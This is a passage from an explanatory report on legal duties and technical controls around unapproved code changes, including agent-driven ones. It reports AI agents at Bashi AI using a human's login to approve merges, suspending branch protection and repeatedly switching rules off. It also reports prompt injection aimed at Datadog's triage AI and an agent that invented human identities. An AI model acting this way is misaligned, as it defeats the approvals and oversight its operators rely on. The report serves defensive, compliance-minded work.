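The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Its original text said "after 9 December", but the EU corrected this to "after 8 December" in May. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

If no more specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and increases the risk or creates a new one. Ines's one-line fix would not be substantial, but a change that made the budgeting app start sending payments might be.

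Each member state must also write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that three of the 27 had finished, 12 had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress. Customers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so those in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law for a while.

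### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of products that contain software, and companies must comply even if nobody is harmed. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission confirmed in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027 under the Act as adopted.

From that date, Pennywell will have to take due care that outside components, including free ones, don't make its app insecure. It must keep a machine-readable list of at least the main components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide a way for people to report them. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains that component. It must also share any fix it has written, which means its engineers or their agents will be sending code to a project that belongs to someone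 else.

The reporting duty covers vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

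A company does not have to report a change just because nobody approved it. Pennywell would probably not have to report that a colleague skipped a review to correct a spelling mistake, but it would have to report a severe incident even if a maintainer had approved the code that caused it.

### Consumer protection in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has long held that poor data security can be one. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of criminals. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015 and let the FTC's case continue, because a company can be responsible for harm it should have foreseen even if someone else caused it more directly.

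A company can also be liable for deceiving customers about its controls. If Pennywell advertises that two engineers review every change, but an AI reviewer approves half of them alone, the claim is false even if all the code is good. The FTC brought a similar case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do. Brinsa notes that Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, supported that case.

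FTC Chair Ferguson spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin in September. His remarks also apply to businesses that use agents, and those businesses remain responsible when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). He suggested that the FTC could act against AI developers under the authority it has over companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

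He argued that "audit trails tell the real story" about what an agent did. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, concludes that the remark creates a federal standard in practice, and that companies will need permanent records of who authorised each task and what the agent was allowed to do. One remark at a public event is weak evidence for that conclusion, but a company that blames an agent will have trouble supporting its account without such records.

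The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). The investigation reportedly covers agents that acted outside their test environments. It concerns AI developers, so its outcome may reveal little about a company like Pennywell.

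Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the FTC should use its existing powers against deception and fraud rather than regulate all of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The FTC has also withdrawn its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. In doing so, it drew on Ferguson's dissent in the case, which had argued for limits on a provider's liability for customers' misuse (Holland & Knight, 2026). Pennywell could not easily rely on that reasoning, because it released the app itself.

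Some experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that act beyond their instructions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. At a Senate hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm raised the problem of intent under the hacking laws. That problem may help Leila but not Pennywell, because the FTC can show that a company's security was unfair to customers without proving that the company intended harm.

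### What auditors ask about a change

Auditors check whether the company followed its own process and whether that process meets the relevant standard. A harmless change merged without approval can therefore still cause problems in an audit.

According to Manji, a company is expected under SOC 2's change management criterion, CC8.1, to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. The criterion does not prescribe review by two people. An auditor can ask who approved a particular change, whether the checks ran first and whether any changes were made outside the usual process. If the company has promised that a second person approves every change, as Bashi AI did, the auditor will test whether that happens.

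Companies that handle payment card data must follow PCI DSS, a security standard set by the card industry. Under requirement 6.2.3, they must review software they have written for themselves before releasing it. If they do this manually, 6.2.3.1 requires a reviewer other than the author, and management must approve the change before release. A company can use automated review instead, but 6.5.1 requires documented approval by an authorised party. An AI reviewer could check the code, but the company would need to show who had the authority to accept it.

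In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls behind their financial reports. For many of these companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The Act does not mention code review, but auditors look at changes to software that affects the accounts and usually expect that a developer can't both write and release such a change alone.

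| Rule | What it applies to | Does it require a second person? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Changes to the systems the audit covers | No, but the company may have promised one |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Manual reviews of a company's own software for card payments | Yes, plus approval by management |
| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | All changes to live systems that the standard covers | Not expressly, but an authorised party must approve |
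| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Controls over systems that affect a listed company's accounts | Not expressly, but auditors usually expect separation of duties |

If Pennywell were listed, its auditor would care little about the spreadsheet export, which only customers use. The code that charges subscriptions matters more because it affects reported revenue. If Marek's old login could still change that code, the auditor could report a weakness even if Marek had never used the login. The weakness would be "material" if there were a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts would go unnoticed.

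### Emergency changes

Suppose Pennywell's app starts double-charging customers at two in the morning. The engineer on call releases a fix on her own, and Tomas reviews it at nine. If Pennywell's written procedure allows this in emergencies, the engineer had permission before she acted, and the review completes the process. An auditor would want to see why she couldn't wait, what she changed and whether Tomas reviewed it within the time allowed.

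Suppose Tomas finds Marek's fix six weeks after Marek merged it into the main branch, likes it and records his approval. Pennywell has accepted the code from the day he approved it, but Marek still merged it without authorisation. If Tomas backdated his approval, he would be creating false evidence.

The late approvals at Bashi AI show only that a person or their agent eventually endorsed the changes. An auditor's decision to accept those changes as emergency changes would depend on what procedure the company had already agreed.

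Under PCI DSS, manual code reviews must take place before release. If a company has a good reason why it can't meet a requirement, it may use an alternative safeguard, called a compensating control, but not to make up for a requirement it missed in the past.

### Forty-eight hours with an unauthorised change

Suppose Pennywell has its EU headquarters in Dublin and also sells its app in the United States. An attacker uses an engineer's stolen token to add code that sends customers' names, bank account numbers and online banking passwords to a stranger. The code goes live at 09:00 on a Monday. An engineer finds it at 09:00 on Wednesday, confirms that data has left the company and removes the code at once. The code has exposed the data of 4,000 people in the EU, 1,200 in California and 800 in New York.

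The main deadlines run from Wednesday, when Pennywell became aware of the breach. The EU deadlines set in hours keep running through the weekend.

| Whom Pennywell must tell | By when | What it must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Thursday 09:00 | An early warning, including whether it suspects an unlawful act |
| The same two bodies | Saturday 09:00 | The nature of the incident, a first assessment and the measures taken |
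| The same two bodies | Within a month of the second notification | The severity, impact and likely cause |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Saturday 09:00 | The kinds of data, approximate numbers of people and records, likely consequences and measures taken |
| Affected customers in the EU | Without undue delay | What happened, the likely consequences and how to protect themselves |
| The FTC, if its rules for financial businesses apply | As soon as possible, within 30 days | The kinds of data, the dates and the number of people affected |
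| Affected customers in California and New York | Without unreasonable delay, within 30 days | What happened, which data it involved and whom to contact |
| California's attorney general | Within 15 days of notifying customers | A sample of the notice |
| New York's attorney general and other state agencies | When it notifies customers | A copy of the notice and the approximate number of people affected |

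The first three entries come from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the next two from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR deadline may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend it from 72 to 96 hours. The FTC's rules for financial businesses probably cover Pennywell, because its app processes people's financial information. Those rules require businesses to report a breach that exposes the unencrypted data of at least 500 people.

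Other states have their own breach laws, with different deadlines and definitions. If the code had exposed only names and account balances, some states might not have required a notice. Pennywell may also have agreed to shorter deadlines with business customers. If the code had taken card details, Pennywell would need to tell the bank that processes its card payments, usually at once. The SOC 2 auditor has no legal right to a notice by a set deadline, but Pennywell should disclose the incident when the auditor asks about that period.

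Pennywell won't know everything by Saturday, but the GDPR lets it send details in stages. To complete the reports, it will need to establish which version of the code was live, when the release began and ended, which credential the attacker used and whose data left its systems. It can find the version in the repository's history. It needs records of network traffic or database queries to work out whose data left, and it may not have kept them.

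None of these notices depends on whether Tomas approved the code. His approval matters more when a regulator examines Pennywell's safeguards or a customer asks for compensation. The EU's highest court considered a similar claim in 2023, after hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that an organisation must prove its security was adequate, though a successful attack does not prove that it was inadequate. The organisation also can't avoid paying compensation merely because outsiders caused the leak. Pennywell would therefore need to show how it had protected the repository that Monday, including what the engineer's token allowed and which checks the code had to pass before release.

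## Which controls would have stopped these changes, and what should a company do after finding one?

If a regulator asks Pennywell how it protected its repository, the company can point to controls at several stages, from proposing a change to releasing it. Each control stops some kinds of unapproved change and misses others.

### Limits on who may propose a change

An owner who turns pull requests off, or limits them to people with write access, loses every useful fix from a stranger. With the write-access limit, Pennywell must also give write access to any trusted outsider whose pull requests it still wants, and anyone who steals her login gets that access too.

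In June, GitHub (2026) added a milder option, a cap on how many pull requests each person without write access may have open in a repository. Pull requests from the person's agent count towards the cap, but drafts do not. Owners can exempt people they trust, and they can apply the cap to all their repositories at once (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (Choinière, 2026) explains that the mapping project GRASS exempted nobody at first because an attacker might hijack even a close collaborator's account.

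DataFusion set its pull request cap at three. Lamb finds that the cap makes contributors choose what matters to them, although the project's queue is still growing. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three maintainers who like the cap, but gives no figures on its effect.

The cap would not have slowed Kai Gritun, who sent most projects only one pull request. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that work across repositories. It also plans to exempt some contributors automatically, for example if the project has already merged one of their pull requests, so an agent could earn an exemption with one merged fix.

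Outsiders can also reach a project through bug reports. At Datadog, hackerbot-claw opened two that contained instructions for the AI that sorts incoming reports. One included an instruction to add the attacker to the file that lists required reviewers. The AI did not follow either, according to Hamsen and colleagues. GitHub (2026) announced in June that owners can now limit bug reports to people with write access, but Pennywell would then not hear from Ines at all.

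AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, instead checks that a person is involved. Contributors must sign a licence agreement through a browser login, which agents handle badly, and the project closes a pull request if nobody signs within a week (GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*). The signing request might have alerted kody-w to his agent's contribution. The check does little to stop an operator from signing once and then leaving the agent to work alone, and agents may soon learn to complete the login.

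### Removing unused access

Plone could have prevented its incident by withdrawing a former contributor's permissions. Owners can do this on the day someone leaves, or set an end date when they grant access. The main drawbacks are the time it takes to check who has access and the risk of offending volunteers.

Programs also keep access they no longer need. AutoGPT found that every tool it had tried and dropped still had permission to use its GitHub account. Datadog searches thousands of repositories for credentials that no pipeline uses any more and deletes those credentials. Removing unused access doesn't help when an attacker steals a credential that somebody still needs.

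### Narrow, short-lived credentials for pipelines

AWS (2025) explained in a second bulletin how the Amazon Q attacker probably obtained the token. An outsider submits a pull request, the build service runs its code automatically, and the code extracts the token that the service uses to reach the repository from the build machine's memory. AWS found that an attacker had used this technique on two of its repositories. This reconciles the hacker's story of a pull request with AWS's account of a misused token.

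AWS advises owners not to build strangers' pull requests automatically on CodeBuild, and to remove write permission from the token unless the build needs it. Owners can also use a filter that admits only trusted accounts. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) describes faulty filters of this kind in four of AWS's own repositories. A faulty filter for account 12345 might also accept 9123456, because the longer number contains the shorter one.

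Datadog issues credentials only when a pipeline needs them. The pipeline proves its identity, receives a credential limited to the task, and loses it soon afterwards. Datadog had to adapt software to do this, which might be expensive for a small company.

When the attacker is an agent, limiting a token's permissions matters more than shortening its life. Hackerbot-claw changed Datadog's repository about two minutes after opening its second pull request, so a token that expired after an hour would still have worked. But Plone's attacker waited two months, by which time a token with a one-month limit would have expired.

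DataFusion now runs outside contributors' tests in their own copies of the repository. It did this because its test queue had grown to more than seven hours, but the change should also keep their code away from the project's credentials.

### Separate accounts for agents, and approvals only people can give

If Bashi AI's agents had used their own accounts, GitHub would have shown which approvals they submitted. Those approvals could still have counted towards a merge, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also lets an account review them. Manji therefore proposes a code owners file, which names who must approve changes to each part of the code, and would list only people. Agents could still comment, but a person would have to approve a change before it was merged.

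In the last two weeks of his study, 71 merges, or about five a day, relied on approvals submitted by agents. A person spending ten minutes on each would have needed about 50 minutes a day to read the changes.

The rule fails if an agent can use a listed person's login. Bashi's agents had Manji's login, so adding his name to the file would have changed nothing until he took the login away from them. The file also needs protection, since anyone who can edit it can choose the approvers. Three days after the study ended, Bashi had not yet made these changes, so Manji has no results from them.

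### Approval of the latest version

Suppose Tomas corrects a line in Ines's pull request and then approves it. GitHub counts this as an approval from someone other than the author, but only Tomas has checked his line.

One GitHub setting cancels existing approvals when somebody adds code. Another requires approval from someone other than the last person who added code. According to Houwing in *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy*, the second setting stops a reviewer from adding a change and approving it alone. A reviewer who makes even a small correction must therefore find someone else to approve it. In a company with two engineers, if one writes a change and the other corrects it, neither can approve it.

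OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from a foundation for open-source security, rates the lack of this setting as a low-severity problem. But changes after approval are common. At Bashi, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests in under three weeks. In 29 cases, someone had only updated the branch to match the main branch. An engineer there said approving an unchanged fix again took "close to zero effort", so the setting may take little time but also encourage people to approve without looking.

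A person who controls two trusted accounts can satisfy both settings.

### Rules that agents cannot change

Bashi's agents could suspend branch protection because they had an administrator's login. Manji's team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but technical controls fully enforced only three, and 35 were just text. An owner who wants a rule to hold must keep administrator credentials away from agents.

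Datadog sets its main rules for the whole organisation, so a pipeline in one repository cannot turn them off. GitHub lets owners test such rules without blocking anything before they enforce them. Owners can also now choose who may dismiss a reviewer's objection, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Previously, anyone with write access could dismiss it and unblock the merge.

The drawback is that somebody with authority must be available to grant an exception in an emergency. An alert can at least show when the rules change. Datadog's *GitHub review settings altered to skip review after PR push* describes an alert that monitors the two settings governing code added after an approval. It would not have detected the change at Bashi, where a script set the number of required approvals to zero, so an owner needs alerts for every setting it relies on.

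### A check before release

Comparing the release with what maintainers approved is the last chance to stop a change. A guest post on SLSA's blog shows how to automate this with Fritoto, a working demonstration project. Before building anything, the release workflow looks up signed records for the exact version of the code. It continues only if those records show that the repository's rules were in force when the code was added.

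A similar check could have stopped Amazon's release, because the attacker wrote the text straight into the repository. It would not have stopped the person who used a stolen token to publish a false version of Cline, because that release skipped Cline's process. To stop a release like that, the service that distributes the software, or the user's computer, would have to check the records too.

### What SLSA requires and what its records prove

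SLSA released version 1.2 of its standard on 24 November 2025 and lists it as the current version (SLSA, 2025). This version added the source track, which covers how code gets into a repository. Tracks for build machines and outside components are still drafts.

| Source level | What the owner must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve its history, with records of who changed it and when |
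| 3 | Enforce the owner's rules continuously on protected branches |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change on those branches |

At SLSA level 4, the two people who must agree to a change can be its author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must approve the final version, and an approval for one branch does not carry over to another. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's own judgement cannot count as either person's agreement. But the repository can check only which accounts approved the change, not whether a human made the decision, which was the problem at Bashi.

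The standard's exception for trusted robots applies only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. This suits a program with fixed rules, but an AI agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads. An outsider might influence the agent through the text of a pull request without changing its code, and the definition does not mention this.

SLSA's build track covers the next stage. A signed build record shows which system built the software, how, and from what inputs (Smith, 2025, *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*). If someone replaces the file after the build, the new file won't match the record. Smith's employer, the software company SAS, aims for the highest build level in most releases and regards two-person review as its "gold standard".

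A build record does not show that the owner wanted the code. A signed record for Amazon's bad release could have been accurate, because Amazon's own system built the release from Amazon's own repository. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) summarises a VentureBeat analysis of recent attacks in which malicious releases carried valid build records. Farrag and Saber likewise conclude that such records show which identity ran a step, not that a person reviewed the change. Records from the source track can include a review, but they identify the reviewer only by account.

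### The incidents against the controls

In the table below, "stopped" means the change would not have got as far as it did, and "revealed" means somebody would have had a clear sign of it. Marks labelled "reported" are based on what the people involved published. The others are inferences that assume the attacker would not have found another way in. The last column covers controls that might seem relevant.

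| Case | Would have stopped it | Would have revealed it | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai Gritun | Pull requests only from people with write access: it had no known access | None: the account looked like a person's | Cap on pull requests: it sent about one per project |
| Gas Town | Pull requests only from people with write access: kody-w had no known access | Separate account for the agent: the maintainers would have seen who was acting | Approval by a person: the maintainers accepted the change |
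| Matplotlib | Approval by a person: Shambaugh refused (reported) | None needed: he had already spotted the agent | Cap on pull requests: one was enough |
| myNetwork | Approval by a person: the maintainer refused (reported) | None: an outsider noticed the code | Separate accounts for agents: this one invented human identities |
| Amazon Q | Pipeline token without write access: it could not have changed the code (reported) | Release check: nobody had approved the text | Signed build record: it would have been accurate |
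| Plone | Removal of unused access: the contributor no longer needed it | Notices of overwritten branches: they exposed most of the code (reported) | Limits on pull requests: the attacker didn't need one |
| Cline | Short-lived publishing credential: the stolen one would probably have expired | Signed build record, if users' computers checked it: the false version would have lacked one | Branch rules: the change never entered the repository |
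| Datadog | Organisation-wide branch rules: they protected the main branch (reported) | Automated screening: it raised an alarm in 33 seconds (reported) | Approval by a person: the pipeline ran first |
| Trivy | Narrow pipeline token: it could not have deleted releases | Alert on repository settings: the attacker made the repository private | Branch rules set only in that repository: the token could probably have removed them |
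| Apify | Rules on every branch: the attacker wrote to several directly | Alert on direct changes: there were several to notice | Limits on pull requests: the attacker had an employee's account |
| Todoist | Credentials that altered workflows can't reach: the attacker could not have collected them | Alert on workflow changes: it could have come hours earlier | Release check: the app's code did not change |
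| Bashi AI's 71 merges | Approval from people whose logins agents can't use: the agents' approvals would not have counted | Separate accounts for agents: the record would have named them | Approval from a second account: GitHub already required one |

Better control of credentials would have helped in most of the attacks that bypassed review, without burdening honest contributors. Separate accounts for agents help a company keep track of the agents its own staff use, but they would have done little against outsiders, who choose their own accounts.

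In the cases of Kai Gritun and Gas Town, the only control here that would clearly have stopped the change also blocks every other contributor the maintainers don't know. The maintainers had accepted code that worked, and they might not have wanted to turn all those contributors away.

### After finding an unapproved change

If a Pennywell engineer finds code on the main branch that nobody remembers approving, she should first pause all releases, including automatic ones, so that the code does not reach more customers.

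Pennywell must next revoke the credential behind the change and save the evidence. If the attacker may still be active, it should revoke the credential first, because that takes seconds and the attacker could use any delay to delete records. It should also replace every other credential the attacker could have reached. At Doist, the first stolen credential led to several more.

Evidence can disappear quickly. mbgsec (2025) found that people were deleting traces of the Amazon Q attack while researchers were still studying it. Anyone who knew the identifiers of a deleted branch's changes could still view them on GitHub, and a public archive had recorded those identifiers. Pennywell should copy the repository's history, the pipeline's logs and GitHub's audit log to a place that the affected accounts cannot change. It should archive suspicious pull requests instead of deleting them, because archiving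 hides them from the public but keeps them for administrators, as Main Branch explains.

If an agent may have been involved, the company also needs to save its transcripts quickly. Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, and wiping an infected laptop would destroy them at once. When Manji began his analysis, he had no transcript of the agent that merged two pull requests against instructions in August, so he had to rely on a note his team wrote that day.

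Datadog's security team works out how far an attacker got by asking which credentials the pipeline could reach, what its token allowed, and whether the attacker could have replaced code or releases. The team checked GitHub's logs and found the branch that hackerbot-claw had created. The team merged a fix about 11 hours after the first malicious pull request.

Pennywell also has to find every version that contains the change, including other branches and releases. It should search by when each change reached the repository, since an attacker can put a false date on a change. Plone's developers missed a change dated several weeks before the attack.

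Pennywell should normally remove the code by adding a new change that reverses the original. Deleting the original from the history would give every later version a new identifier and make the incident harder to reconstruct. SLSA allows such deletion only for legal or privacy reasons. Copies may survive elsewhere, so a leaked password is not safe to use even after it is deleted from the history.

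If the code has reached users, the company must withdraw the release and help users check whether they have it. AWS withdrew the bad version of its extension and published a fingerprint for identifying the file. The malicious code never ran, but AWS did not disclose in its first bulletin that the code had reached users. Pennywell should examine the released file before telling customers what happened, while still meeting the legal deadlines for notices.

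Finally, a named person must decide what happens to the code. The record of this decision should give the exact version of the code, what was decided, why and when, and it should come from an account that no agent can use. A record written by an agent shows only what the agent reported.

### A useful fix that customers already depend on

Suppose Pennywell discovers Marek's fix six weeks after he used his old login to add it. Three releases have included the fix, and customers' spreadsheets are now complete. If the company removes it, the spreadsheets will start losing rows again.

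Keeping the change rewards Marek for bypassing the rules and may teach others to do the same. That is a good reason to withdraw his access and investigate what else he did, but a weaker reason to remove the change, because removal would damage the accounts of customers who had no part in what he did.

Pennywell can decide what to do about the access separately from what to do about the code. It handles the access as an incident, whatever Marek's motives were. Meanwhile, an engineer who had no part in the change reads all of it, including anything added alongside the useful line. This might take an hour for a one-line fix. If nobody can quickly work out what the code does, the company should remove it and warn customers about the exports.

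If the fix is sound, Pennywell still needs to approve it properly, but the code is already on the main branch, so there is nothing left to merge. An engineer could open one pull request that removes Marek's version and adds a reviewed replacement. Customers would have the fix throughout, and the history would show when the company accepted the code. The approval must carry its real date. Under SLSA, the company could not claim unbroken two-person review for the six weeks before that date.

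Pennywell may also prefer to rewrite the fix, especially if the code is longer and it is unsure of its right to use it. The AutoGPT project sometimes closes an outsider's pull request, builds the fix itself and credits the outsider as a co-author. Pennywell could do the same for Ines. It might thank Marek privately and leave his name off, so that the credit does not look like permission.

Leaving the fix in place without telling anyone is the easiest option but probably the worst, because the next person to investigate a fault in that code would find an unexplained change by a former employee.

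### Good contributors and urgent fixes

Strict controls can drive away people whose help an owner wants. Lamb used to feel that anyone who made the effort to contribute deserved a careful review, and he believes this attitude helped DataFusion grow. Giving it up was "deeply demotivating" for him. The person who sent Eve a small, tested fix written by Claude could not have done so if Eve had limited pull requests to people with write access.

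The objection applies mainly to limits on who may propose a change. Honest contributors won't notice if the pipeline's token has limited permissions or a former employee has lost access. A cap on pull requests affects few newcomers, since most send only one, and the fix for Eve would not have counted towards it because it was a draft.

AutoGPT still accepts pull requests from agents. It puts instructions where agents will read them, requires enough tests to cover the new code, and warns agents that it will automatically close any pull request that ignores its template. The warning was enough to make agents follow the template, so the project never had to run the software it had built to close their pull requests. Nicholas Tindle, one of its engineers, says the project now receives very few pull requests that don't work, although many don't fit its plans. He is more lenient when somebody ignores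 the template, because that person is probably human. His account comes from an interview and includes no figures, but it suggests that a project can require more of agents without excluding people.

An owner can also accept bug reports but no outside code, as the developers of the database SQLite do. Ines's most useful contribution was noticing that a row was missing, and she could have reported that without an agent.

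The worry about urgent fixes is harder to answer, because a company whose app is charging customers twice cannot wait most of a day for a fix. At Bashi, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours once the team worked under the approval rule. Manji warns against blaming the rule alone, because the team also changed its tests, merged changes one at a time and had a large backlog.

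Pennywell could keep a second engineer on call who can approve a fix within minutes. If it is too small for that, it could give one person an emergency account that bypasses the rules for a single change. Using the account would alert the rest of the team, and someone else would review the fix the next morning. Agents must not have access to the login. Bashi's agents repeatedly used its emergency procedure to switch the rules off over two days.
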